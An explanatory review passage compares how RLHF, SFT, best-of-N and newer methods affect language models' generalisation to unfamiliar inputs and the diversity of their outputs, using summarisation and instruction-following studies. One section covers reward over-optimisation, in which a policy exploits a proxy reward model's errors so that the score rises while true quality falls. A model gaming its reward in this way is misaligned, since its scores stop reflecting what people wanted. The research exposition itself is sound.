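Kirk and colleagues weakened this check further by using another reward model as the judge instead of GPT-4. They trained it on the full set of human preferences. RLHF and best-of-N both favour outputs that a reward model scores highly, and two reward models trained on overlapping data will probably share some mistakes. A summary that benefits from a shared mistake would get a high score from the judge without being any better. SFT doesn't optimise for a reward model's score, so it can't gain this advantage.

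### How much diversity RLHF removed

The differences in diversity are much larger. The LLaMA model's per-input EAD fell from roughly 0.8 after SFT to roughly 0.4 after RLHF, judging from the charts. Per-input Sentence-BERT diversity also fell substantially, but the models' average NLI diversity scores were within a few thousandths of each other. RLHF therefore reduced variety in wording and topic, but Kirk and colleagues found no change in how often the summaries contradicted or entailed one another.

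For OPT they published exact figures, averaged over the three ways of splitting the data.

| OPT model | Per-input EAD, SFT | Per-input EAD, RLHF | Per-input Sentence-BERT, SFT | Per-input Sentence-BERT, RLHF | Across-input Sentence-BERT, SFT | Across-input Sentence-BERT, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 0.81 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 350M | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
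| 1.3B | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 2.7B | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 6.7B | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

RLHF removed almost all per-input diversity. The largest OPT model's EAD score averaged 0.07 after RLHF. Sixteen identical copies of one short summary would score about 0.06, because they contain about a sixteenth of the distinct n-grams that EAD expects. For the beach post, a score like that would mean the same summary sixteen times, perhaps with a few words changed. The collapse was also severe in the two smallest models, even though reward models of that size did no better than chance at predicting which summary people preferred, so RLHF can apparently narrow the outputs even when the reward model is poor.

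NLI diversity did fall for OPT, from 0.06 to −1.54 in the largest model. Only the direction is informative, because these scores are on a different scale from the LLaMA scores and from the earlier formula, which can't go below zero. The fall makes sense if the summaries were nearly identical, because a sentence entails its own copy. The LLaMA summaries kept more variety, and most pairs of sentences from them may have been neither contradictory nor equivalent, which would leave little for the measure to detect.

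The evidence about across-input diversity is weaker. For LLaMA, RLHF scored below SFT on EAD and Sentence-BERT diversity by a few hundredths at most. Best-of-16 scored about the same as SFT or higher, so Kirk and colleagues argue that the reward model alone can't explain the drop. They connect the drop to "mode collapse", the pseudonymous writer janus's 2022 idea that RLHF models drift towards one style of text whatever the input. They believe theirs is the first rigorous demonstration that RLHF causes this across inputs.

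The OPT figures only partly support that claim. The smallest model lost across-input diversity, with EAD falling from 0.86 to 0.69. At 6.7 billion parameters, the size closest to LLaMA 7B, RLHF and SFT had identical across-input scores on all three measures, even though the RLHF model wrote practically one summary per post. A small drop in LLaMA 7B and no drop in an OPT model of similar size are weak evidence for a general tendency.

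Kirk and colleagues reported per-input diversity only for SFT and RLHF, so their results don't show how much variety per post remains when the reward model selects outputs but never trains the policy. Generating sixteen best-of-16 outputs per post would have required 256 samples for each post, or 128,000 for all 500 posts.

The metrics may well be why the initial instruction-following experiments found no meaningful differences in diversity. But the experiments can't rule out that these particular RLHF models hadn't lost much diversity.

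### A stronger KL penalty reduced both performance and diversity

To test whether a heavier KL penalty preserves diversity, Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA summarisers with β at 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Win rates generally fell as the penalty grew, as expected. Per-input diversity also fell, although a heavier penalty should keep the RLHF model closer to the SFT model, which is more diverse.

This result rules out an easy remedy, at least for this model and task. It also shows that performance and diversity did not always trade off against each other. Performance rose and diversity fell when Kirk and colleagues moved from SFT to RLHF, but both fell when they varied the penalty within RLHF.

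### How far GPT-4 agreed with people

All the LLaMA win rates depend on GPT-4's judgement, so Kirk and colleagues checked it against human judgement in summarisation. They first had GPT-4 choose the better summary in pairs that people had already compared. It agreed with the human choice on 71.7% of the Reddit pairs and 65.5% of the news pairs, which is about as often as people agree with one another on the same kinds of pairs (about 70% and 66%).

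The other check used outputs from the study's models. For 25 Reddit posts and 25 news articles, two people compared the SFT and RLHF summaries each with the reference.

| | Reddit, RLHF | Reddit, SFT | News, RLHF | News, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate according to GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| Win rate according to people | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Agreement between GPT-4 and people | 69% | 72% | 74% | 72% |

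On news, GPT-4 gave RLHF three times the win rate of SFT, while human labellers gave them the same win rate. Their judgements also differ on which method had the larger generalisation gap. Between Reddit and news, SFT lost 32 points and RLHF lost 16 according to GPT-4, but SFT lost 10 and RLHF lost 18 according to the labellers.

With only 25 articles, none of these differences is reliable. GPT-4's win rates of 0.24 and 0.08 correspond to six and two wins out of 25. People might well have preferred RLHF on the full test set, and they did prefer it on Reddit posts in the much larger human evaluation by Stiennon and colleagues. Still, the 25-article comparison was the study's only direct human evidence about RLHF on unfamiliar inputs, and it didn't show an advantage.

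On the news summaries, GPT-4 agreed with the labellers 72% and 74% of the time. This is only slightly better than always choosing the reference, which the labellers preferred 70% of the time, so Kirk and colleagues are generous in describing the agreement as good. On Reddit, GPT-4 did clearly better than always choosing the reference, which would have matched the labellers 60% of the time for SFT and 52% for RLHF.

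For instruction following, the study ran no human check of its own and relied on earlier validation of the AlpacaEval judge. The Sequential Instructions result, the best evidence that RLHF copes better with new kinds of input, therefore depends on GPT-4's evaluations alone.

### Do the results show a trade-off?

In *Understanding the Effects RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, the slides for their conference talk, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues summarise the findings by rating RLHF high on generalisation and low on diversity, and SFT the reverse. An earlier slide is labelled "Larger Generalisation Gap for SFT". That is true of Sequential Instructions, but the gaps were similar in the main summarisation results.

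Whether the experiments show a trade-off between generalisation and diversity depends on what "generalisation" means. If it means the score on unfamiliar inputs, then RLHF generalised better, as judged by GPT-4, and produced less diverse output in one task, summarisation. But RLHF also scored higher on familiar inputs, so the trade-off is between performance and diversity. If generalisation means a smaller drop in score when the inputs change, then RLHF had a clear advantage only on Sequential Instructions, and Kirk and colleagues found no loss of diversity in those models. The OPT experiments come closest to showing both a smaller drop and a loss of diversity in the same models, but the changes in inputs were mild and the judge may favour RLHF.

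Kirk and colleagues suspect that, past some limit, a model can gain performance only by giving up diversity, and that current methods have not reached that limit. Comparing three methods can't locate it, because a better method might improve on all three.

The paper suggests considering SFT for writing stories, for red-teaming and for tasks where a user samples many outputs and keeps the good ones, and using RLHF for chatbots that will face unfamiliar requests. The advice on RLHF follows fairly directly from the instruction-following results. The advice on SFT extrapolates from summaries of Reddit posts, which are short and tied to a source text, to tasks that are neither.

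The frozen layers may also have affected the results. Kirk and colleagues compared frozen and fully trainable versions of the three smallest OPT models and found that freezing reduced performance about as much as moving down one model size. At 1.3 billion parameters, for example, the SFT model's ROUGE-1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference summary, was 0.221 with freezing and 0.235 without. They made this comparison only for SFT and reward models, so they did not test how much diversity PPO would have removed from a fully trainable network or how well that network would have handled news articles.

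## What does the reward model contribute?

A reward model only scores summaries that a policy has written, but those scores can affect both the generalisation and the output diversity of the final model. Generalisation depends on whether the scores stay accurate on unfamiliar inputs. Diversity depends on which outputs score highest, because selection and training make those outputs more common and the others rarer.

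### Accuracy on news articles

Kirk and colleagues tested their LLaMA reward model on pairs of summaries that people had compared. It gave the summary people preferred the higher score in 75.8% of the Reddit pairs and 71.6% of the news pairs. They call this near-perfect generalisation because people also agree less often about news summaries, which lowers the best accuracy any model could reach.

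A rough calculation supports them. Suppose a share $p$ of people would choose the more popular summary in every pair. Two people then agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, and a perfect reward model matches a random person with probability $p$, which is the ceiling on its accuracy. The agreement rate of about 70% on Reddit implies a ceiling of 82%, and the rate of about 66% on news implies 78%. This drop in the ceiling would account for roughly three of the 4.2 points that the reward model lost. The ceilings are approximate because real pairs differ in how much people disagree about them.

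From this, Kirk and colleagues infer that the SFT model caused all of best-of-16's drop in performance on news. If the reward model had also become worse at choosing among summaries, best-of-16's performance should have dropped more than the SFT model's, but both dropped by the same amount. This explanation is plausible, but the accuracy figures don't test it directly. The news pairs came from Stiennon and colleagues' experiments, not from the LLaMA SFT model, and ranking sixteen summaries by one model is probably harder than ranking summaries from different systems.

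The OPT experiments don't show how each kind of shift affects a reward model, because Kirk and colleagues didn't publish accuracy for each one. They split the preference data by post length, sentiment and forum, as they had split the posts, and trained reward models on 45,000 to 52,000 comparisons per split. They published overall accuracy only for the three smallest model sizes. With most layers frozen, it was 48% at 125 million parameters, 50% at 350 million and 54% at 1.3 billion.

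The results for individual splits show how much best-of-64 improved on SFT according to the judge, which was itself a reward model. Best-of-64 beat SFT only above 350 million parameters, about where the accuracy of the reward model used for selection rose above chance, and its advantage grew with size. Raising N from 2 to 32 widened the generalisation gap for small models but not for large ones. Selection may therefore carry over to new kinds of post only when the reward model is good enough, but these results don't measure the reward model's accuracy on each split.

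### How far best-of-16 moves the outputs

Because best-of-N involves no reinforcement learning, it shows how much selection alone can change. Imagine ranking every output the SFT model could write for one post by its reward. Give each output a position $u$ between 0 (worst) and 1 (best), so that a random sample is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of $N$ samples lies below $u$ only if all $N$ do, which has probability $u^N$. Its probability density is therefore $N u^{N-1}$, whereas a single sample has density 1. Averaging the logarithm of their ratio over the selected outputs gives the KL divergence:

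$$D_{\text{KL}} = \int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \ln\!\big(N u^{N-1}\big)\, du = \ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The second term appears because the average of $\ln u$ over the selected outputs is $-1/N$. For $N = 16$ the divergence is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true value if the samples are independent, no two different outputs tie on reward, and every output is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the $N$ samples. A model that can write only two summaries of the beach post, each half the time, doesn't meet the last condition, and its divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however large $N$ is.

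If no output has a probability above $\delta$, the formula overstates the divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, which is 0.05 nats for $N = 16$ and $\delta = 1/10{,}000$. Summaries of a few dozen words probably come close to meeting this condition at temperature 1. Kirk and colleagues drew their best-of-16 samples at temperature 0.7 because it gave better results, but the lower temperature makes repeats more likely. The 1.84 nats would then measure the divergence from the SFT model at temperature 0.7, not at temperature 1.

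The density $N u^{N-1}$ never exceeds $N$, so best-of-16 can make an output at most sixteen times as likely as before. If one in a hundred SFT summaries opened with a stock phrase, and the reward model always scored those summaries highest, about 15% of summaries would open with the phrase after best-of-16. PPO has no such limit and could in principle make almost every summary open with it.

The effect of best-of-16 sampling on per-input diversity depends on how varied the SFT model's outputs are. If the SFT model could write 10,000 equally likely summaries of a post, best-of-16 would leave as much uncertainty as a choice among about 1,600 equally likely summaries. With only two equally likely summaries, it would return the higher-scoring one 65,535 times out of 65,536. Even in the first case, the summaries it tends to return might resemble one another if the reward model scores one style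 above the others.

### Why summaries of different posts stay different

Best-of-16 chooses among summaries of the same post. Whichever it chooses, summaries of different posts will still differ because the posts do. Selection could make them more alike only by favouring a feature that summaries of any post can share, such as an opening phrase or a tone, and it can make that feature at most sixteen times as common.

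The OPT results from Kirk and colleagues mostly fit this account. Best-of-64 scored within 0.01 of SFT on across-input EAD at every size. Its Sentence-BERT diversity was 0.71 or 0.72, compared with 0.73 or 0.74 for SFT, so selection alone reduced variety slightly. RLHF reduced it far more in the smallest model but not at all in the largest.

### When higher scores mean worse outputs

Optimising a policy against a reward model can produce poor outputs even when the reward model is right about most pairs. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Having people judge outputs at every stage of optimisation would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons.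 They then optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

At first both scores rose. Later the proxy's score continued to rise while the gold score fell, which is called reward over-optimisation. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold scores followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d).$$

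Here $\alpha$ reflects how quickly the score improves at first, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. (This $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) The values differ between the two methods. With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = 2$, which is a divergence of 4 nats, or about 150 samples. Best-of-16 would already achieve 90% of the peak, and drawing more than 150 samples would make the outputs worse.

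Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to $N = 1{,}000$, then found that it predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

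Random error is part of the explanation. If a proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, choosing the highest scores also selects for high noise. When quality and noise are normally distributed and vary equally, each extra point of proxy score brings only half a point of quality. Because this would slow the rise in quality but not reverse it, Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline needs a further explanation, such as noise with a different distribution or errors that grow as the policy reaches unusual outputs.

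Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for the same improvement, so a divergence of 1.84 nats doesn't represent the same amount of optimisation in best-of-16 as in PPO. Adding a KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training earlier and didn't raise the gold score at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

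The rise and fall also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for DPO and related methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 instead of gold scores. The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in $d$. Fitting a model to limited preference data seems to be enough to cause the problem. It is less clear how the severity depends on the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for this.

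### Tests on new domains and on the policy's own outputs

News summaries are a mild test for a reward model trained on Reddit summaries, because the task stays the same. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) includes harder tests. It compares explicit reward models, which are trained to output a judgement, with implicit ones, which use a DPO-style policy's own probabilities as the score. Both kinds were at least 97% accurate on mathematics comparisons like those in training. When the answers were reworded, the explicit model was 92% accurate and the implicit one 52%. In a different domain, the explicit model scored 56% and the implicit one 52%, both little better than chance. We therefore can't assume that larger shifts would cause only the small loss seen in Kirk and colleagues' study.

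The outputs that the reward model scores can be unfamiliar too. Most benchmarks measure its accuracy on a fixed set of answers, whereas in RLHF it scores only outputs from the current policy. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that benchmark accuracy may therefore be misleading. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the policy's outputs gradually move away from the reward model's training data during training, which makes the scores less reliable and easier to exploit. The survey recommends testing the policy with something other than the reward model used to train it.

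*RewardBench 2* (2025) provides direct evidence that the match between reward model and policy matters in PPO. Some of its reward models were mismatched with the policy or had trained on prompts from a different distribution. These models did well on the benchmark and in best-of-N, but policies trained against them with PPO lagged behind. Among four well-matched reward models, benchmark scores ranged from 60.0 to 68.7, but the PPO-trained policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.4.

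Best-of-N may work despite a mismatch because it never moves far from the original policy. It also uses only the order of the reward model's scores, which is all that accuracy measures. PPO also uses the size of the scores, so a reward model that ranks outputs correctly but greatly exaggerates some differences could still distort training.

Best-of-16 beat RLHF in summarisation, but RLHF beat best-of-16 in instruction following. Kirk and colleagues did not investigate this result, but the reward models' training data might explain it. The summarisation reward model was trained on Stiennon and colleagues' comparisons, which involved summaries by other models and people. The instruction-following reward model was trained on comparisons of the SFT model's own outputs, which should suit PPO better. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so this is a guess.

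### One score for people who disagree

People often want different things, so the single score a reward model gives each output can't always match what everyone wants. Kirk and colleagues point out that such a model can in theory learn any transitive ranking, meaning one in which A ranks above C whenever A ranks above B and B above C. But when two annotators have opposite tastes, training has to merge their rankings into one.

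The loss function determines how. Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of annotators who prefer output $i$ to output $j$. If every pair of outputs appears equally often in the data and the model is flexible enough, minimising the pairwise loss gives scores that satisfy

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \sum_{j \neq i} p_{ij} \quad \text{for every output } i.$$

The left side increases with an output's score, so the scores rank outputs by their average share of wins. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) identifies this ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate points on each ballot for every rival ranked below it.

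The winner under this rule may not be the majority's favourite. Suppose there are three summaries of the beach post. A is short, B is more detailed, and C is detailed but clumsy. Sixty per cent of annotators rank them A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins 40% of the time against A but always beats C, for an average of 70%. B gets the highest score, although most annotators prefer A. Without C, A would win, so the ranking depends on which other outputs are in the data as well as on what people prefer.

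When there are only two possible outputs, optimising against the reward model favours the one most annotators prefer. If 55% of annotators prefer the summary that mentions the young man's nerves, its score is 0.2 higher than the other's. An SFT model might write each summary half the time, which is close to the split among annotators. Best-of-16 would then return the majority's choice more than 99.99% of the time. The result would be the same if 95% of annotators agreed, because selection depends only on which score is higher. The size of the difference does affect reinforcement learning, but it also moves the policy towards the higher-scoring summary.

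*MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proves that RLHF with a single reward can't align a model with diverse preferences. In its example, a majority group and a minority group both give feedback, but training follows the majority and ignores the minority completely. The paper proposes learning separate rewards for different groups and training the policy to do as well as possible for whichever group is worst off. This keeps a minority from being ignored, but the policy could still settle on one compromise answer for everyone.

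*Distributional Preference Learning* estimates a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single score, to account for "hidden context" such as who the annotator was. Suppose half the annotators would score an answer +2 and half −2, while everyone would score a bland alternative 0. Both answers average 0, but the wide spread of scores for the first shows that annotators disagree about it. A developer could use this information to avoid contested answers or to keep some of them. These choices would have opposite effects on diversity.

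The loss of minority answers can also make a model's probabilities less reliable. Chaudhari and colleagues note that pretrained models are often well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 30% probability are right about 30% of the time. RLHF models may lose this calibration as their distributions shift towards the likelier answers.

Choosing a reward model to suit individual users is difficult as well. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) ranks reward models on personal preferences and compares that ranking with their performance in best-of-N and PPO. The rank correlations were weak, at 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO, but higher than the 0.09 and 0.03 for a personalised version of Chatbot Arena, a source of human votes on chatbot answers.

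## Do later experiments agree that reinforcement learning generalises better than supervised fine-tuning?

Kirk and colleagues tested one reinforcement learning algorithm, PPO, on models from early 2023 or earlier. In January 2026, Karouzos and colleagues again tested the shift from Reddit posts to news articles, with newer models and more training methods. They too got better news summaries from reinforcement learning than from SFT alone. However, DPO did about as well without reinforcement learning, so the advantage may come from the preference data.

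### Three methods tied on news

Karouzos and colleagues used two pretrained models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, to compare SFT alone with SFT followed by DPO, PPO, GRPO, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) or odds-ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). KTO and ORPO are offline methods, like DPO. KTO learns from single outputs labelled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss and has no reference policy. GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, compared each summary with the reference summary. The table shows the results for Llama when all the training data came from Reddit.

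| Training | Win rate on Reddit (%) | Win rate on news (%) | Gap (points) | Sentence-BERT diversity on news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 | not reported |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 | 0.46 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 | 0.24 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.06 | 51.10 | 29.96 | 0.41 |
| SFT, then ORPO | 60.96 | 35.30 | 25.66 | 0.32 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 | 0.35 |
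| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 | 0.21 |

DPO, GRPO and PPO scored within two points of one another on news, and all three beat SFT by at least 22 points. The gaps between their Reddit and news scores differ widely only because their Reddit scores do. GRPO's gap is small because it added just three points to SFT's Reddit score, whereas DPO added thirty. Karouzos and colleagues describe DPO as over-specialised in Reddit posts and GRPO as protected against this. But DPO did about as well as GRPO on news, so a developer who needed both kinds of summary would choose DPO.

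PPO's negative gap is not a success either, because PPO lowered the model's score on Reddit by 15 points, to slightly below the pretrained model's score. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the drop partly to PPO's instability and to forgetting.

The OLMo results give another reason not to rank methods by their gaps. When SFT used a mixture of Reddit and news data and the later stage used Reddit preferences, DPO won 66.9% of comparisons on news summaries, GRPO 55.9% and PPO 42.9%. Their gaps were 20.9, 16.6 and 3.4 points, so PPO had the smallest gap but also the lowest win rate on news. With Reddit data alone, GRPO and PPO beat SFT on news by only about three or four points, and both had larger gaps than SFT.

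As in the 2023 study, the preference methods used human comparisons that SFT did not, about 92,000 here. The extra data could explain why one offline and two online methods improved so much on news. It can't be the whole explanation, because ORPO used the same comparisons and did no better than SFT.

When the questions shifted from engineering to cooking, Llama's win rate was 60.1% after SFT and 61.5% after DPO, about the same as before fine-tuning. The judge may have missed some failures. One user asked whether the vegetables under a roasting turkey serve a purpose, and the DPO model replied by describing dripping fat, smoke and oven fires. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to consider whether an answer suited a cooking forum, the win rate fell to 57.1% for SFT and 57.6% for DPO.

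In the last shift, models trained on requests about cybercrime were tested on requests about violence. The score was the percentage of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag as unsafe. Llama scored 39.5% on violence after GRPO, while SFT models scored between 39% and 42%. Among models trained without data about violence, OLMo with KTO, an offline method, scored highest at 76.5%. Reinforcement learning therefore clearly outperformed SFT in only one of the three tasks, and DPO also outperformed SFT in that task.

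### Lower diversity, but not always because of reinforcement learning

All five preference methods reduced Llama's diversity on news articles, as the table shows. PPO reduced it most, in both wording and meaning. Its EAD was 0.63, compared with 0.86 for SFT, 0.75 for DPO and 0.68 for GRPO. These results support the 2023 finding of lower diversity, but they also show that offline methods can cause a large loss of diversity.

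Some of SFT's diversity may have been variation among poor summaries, and comparing a poor model with a better one can exaggerate how much training reduces diversity. The SFT model trained only on Reddit posts won 36% of comparisons on news. An SFT model trained on both Reddit and news won 57%, with a Sentence-BERT diversity of 0.31. GRPO trained only on Reddit won 59%, with a diversity of 0.35. At roughly equal quality, the GRPO summaries were no less varied in meaning, although their wording was more repetitive (EAD of 0.68 against 0.87).

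The most severe loss came from training on synthetic summaries. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, write three summaries of each news article in the training set. They used these summaries as demonstrations for SFT and as the preferred outputs for the other methods, with the original reference summaries as the rejected outputs. SFT on this data won 83.37% of comparisons on news, the best result in the main experiment. With a tenth of the data, KTO reached 84.38%.

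News was no longer an unfamiliar domain for these models, so their scores don't measure out-of-distribution generalisation. The scores also depend on the judge. In a check of the training data, GPT-5-nano rated the larger model's summary above the reference 96.5% of the time, so a student that copied the larger model's style would score very well.

Sentence-BERT diversity fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO. The models also repeated themselves across articles, which a judge that reads one summary at a time cannot detect. In one set of examples, summaries of articles about food trends, a Greek island and video technology in football all began with "The article discusses". Karouzos and colleagues found such templates in about 10% of the summaries, almost exactly the larger model's own rate, but in only 0.2% of the human references.

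PPO and GRPO produced more diverse outputs with the same data, scoring 0.22 and 0.25, and GRPO's win rate on news was only three points lower, at 80.2%. Both started from an SFT model whose diversity was 0.07, so reinforcement learning made its outputs more varied. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that diversity was higher because the policy trained on its own samples and because the KL penalty kept it near the reference policy. If the reference policy was the SFT model, as is usual, the penalty should have limited diversity. Training on the model's own samples is the more plausible reason, but the experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

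### A second look at instructions with several steps

The best evidence for RLHF in 2023 came from Sequential Instructions, the test set of requests with several related steps. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026) reused it with the same base model, LLaMA 7B. Llama-3.1-70B rated factuality, conciseness and safety separately, and the metric was the share of answers at least as good as the reference.

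Averaged over all the qualities Janiak and colleagues measured, PPO had a smaller generalisation gap than SFT. On Sequential Instructions at temperature 0.1, the average gap was 6.2 points for PPO and 20.5 for SFT. But most of that difference came from safety and from "proactivity", which means offering a constructive alternative when refusing a harmful request. They trained PPO on examples of safe and unsafe answers but did not train the SFT model on any, so the SFT model's poor safety scores are weak evidence about SFT as a method.

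Factuality, which they defined for instructions as accuracy and completeness, is a fairer comparison. On Sequential Instructions, the gap in factuality was 0.3 points for SFT and 1.7 for PPO, so neither lost much. On AlpacaEval, it was 14.1 points for SFT and 17.3 for PPO. If RLHF made models better at completing every part of an unfamiliar request, PPO should have had the smaller gap here.

The different judge and scoring rule might explain the change from 2023. Answer length might too, because the earlier PPO model tended to write long answers and Janiak and colleagues' did not. This fits the suspicion that length helped the earlier model but doesn't prove it.

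### Rewards from a checker

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B with verifiable rewards, which mostly avoid the errors of a learned reward model. Each of the two training tasks had a rule that the researchers could change at test time.

In the first task, a card game, the model receives four cards and must write an equation that equals 24, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. At test time they counted as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt stated the new rule. With a king, a 6, a 5 and a 3, for example, 10 + 6 + 5 + 3 is correct under the training rule. Under the new rule, the same cards add up to 27, but (13 − 5) × (6 − 3) equals 24.

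The other task was to follow written directions through city streets. The model trained with compass directions such as "north" and "southwest" and then had to answer with "left", "right", "slightly left" or "slightly right". Chu and colleagues also tested changes in appearance by using cards of a different colour and streets in other cities. They continued training the same SFT checkpoint with either PPO or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation.

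| Unfamiliar test | Starting checkpoint (%) | After PPO (%) | After more SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards as text, new values | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards as images, new values | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation as text, new directions | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation with images, new directions | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |
| Cards as images, new colour | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
| Navigation with images, new cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

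The card results are shares of games solved, and the results for new directions are shares of correct steps. PPO raised every score, while further SFT lowered them all. This supports reinforcement learning much more strongly than the summarisation experiments do, because the two methods had opposite effects on the scores for unfamiliar inputs themselves.

The card results are still weaker than the title suggests. PPO raised the solution rate under the new rule by only 3.5 points, to 15%. The gain also depended on the number of attempts, because the checker commented on each wrong answer and the model could try again. With the same amount of computation, PPO improved performance under the new rule by 0.48 points with one attempt and by 5.99 points with ten.

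The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% in navigation may also have occurred because SFT locked the model into one form of answer, without destroying any spatial skill. A model that continues to answer "north" when the prompt allows only "left" and "right" will get nearly every step wrong, even if it knows which way to go. That would still be a serious failure to follow instructions.

PPO also depended on the SFT stage before it. When Chu and colleagues applied PPO directly to the base model in the card game, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling answers that the checker couldn't score. When they started from a checkpoint with too much SFT, PPO could not restore performance under the new rule. Their experiments therefore support using reinforcement learning after a moderate amount of SFT rather than in place of it.

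### Keeping old skills

Fine-tuning on one task can also damage a model's performance on others, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how much forgetting SFT and reinforcement learning cause. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no explicit KL penalty. They tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge and programming.

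Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best combinations of performance on the new and old tasks, because a comparison at one setting could be unfair to either method. Performance on the old tasks hardly changed after GRPO. SFT reached similar accuracy on the new tasks but greatly reduced performance on the old ones, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

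Forgetting is related to generalisation but isn't the same thing. The navigation model lost 79 points after SFT, which looks like forgetting because the starting checkpoint could already use the new directions. In the summarisation results, however, Llama won only 16% of comparisons on news before fine-tuning, so keeping an existing skill can't explain its improvement to nearly 60%.

Shenfeld and colleagues found that they could predict forgetting from how far training had moved the model's outputs on the new task. They measured this as the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned policies, averaged over prompts from that task. To save compute, they studied it in a small network that had learned to recognise pictures of digits and clothes, which they then fine-tuned to distinguish even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of a 4. A quadratic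 curve in the KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes, for SFT and reinforcement learning alike. In the language models it accounted for 71%. The size of the change in the small network's parameters predicted forgetting much less well, accounting for 34% to 58% of the variation.

### Better data for supervised fine-tuning

If the distance from the original policy matters more than the training method, SFT should cause little forgetting when its targets are close to what the model already does. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this in the digit task by calculating which correct labels required the least movement from the original network and using them for SFT. The network then forgot even less than after reinforcement learning. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning matched reinforcement learning's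 balance between learning and forgetting.

These are the strongest results against the view that SFT is inherently worse, but neither offers an easy substitute for reinforcement learning. One relies on calculating the best labels, which is possible for ten digits but not for essays, and the other uses demonstrations from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

*Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, also treats the gap in generalisation as a data problem and proposes closing it by filtering the examples used for SFT. It notes that relatively small models can reason better after SFT on another model's outputs than after reinforcement learning, but acknowledges that SFT's weaker generalisation may remain a problem.

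In the summarisation study, adding news articles to the SFT data brought Llama nearly to the level that GRPO reached with Reddit data alone. The order of training also mattered. SFT on news followed by SFT on Reddit gave a win rate of 56% on news, while the reverse order gave 35%, a difference almost as large as the one between SFT and GRPO. However, these models had seen news articles in training, so the results don't show that SFT generalises as well as GRPO from the same data. Broader training data is often the practical solution because it can make generalisation to an unfamiliar domain unnecessary.

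To separate these effects, Karouzos and colleagues also had the larger model summarise the Reddit posts. SFT on those summaries won 44% of comparisons on news, compared with 36% for SFT on the original Reddit summaries and 83% for SFT on the larger model's news summaries. Better demonstrations therefore added 8 percentage points, and training on news articles instead of Reddit posts added another 39.

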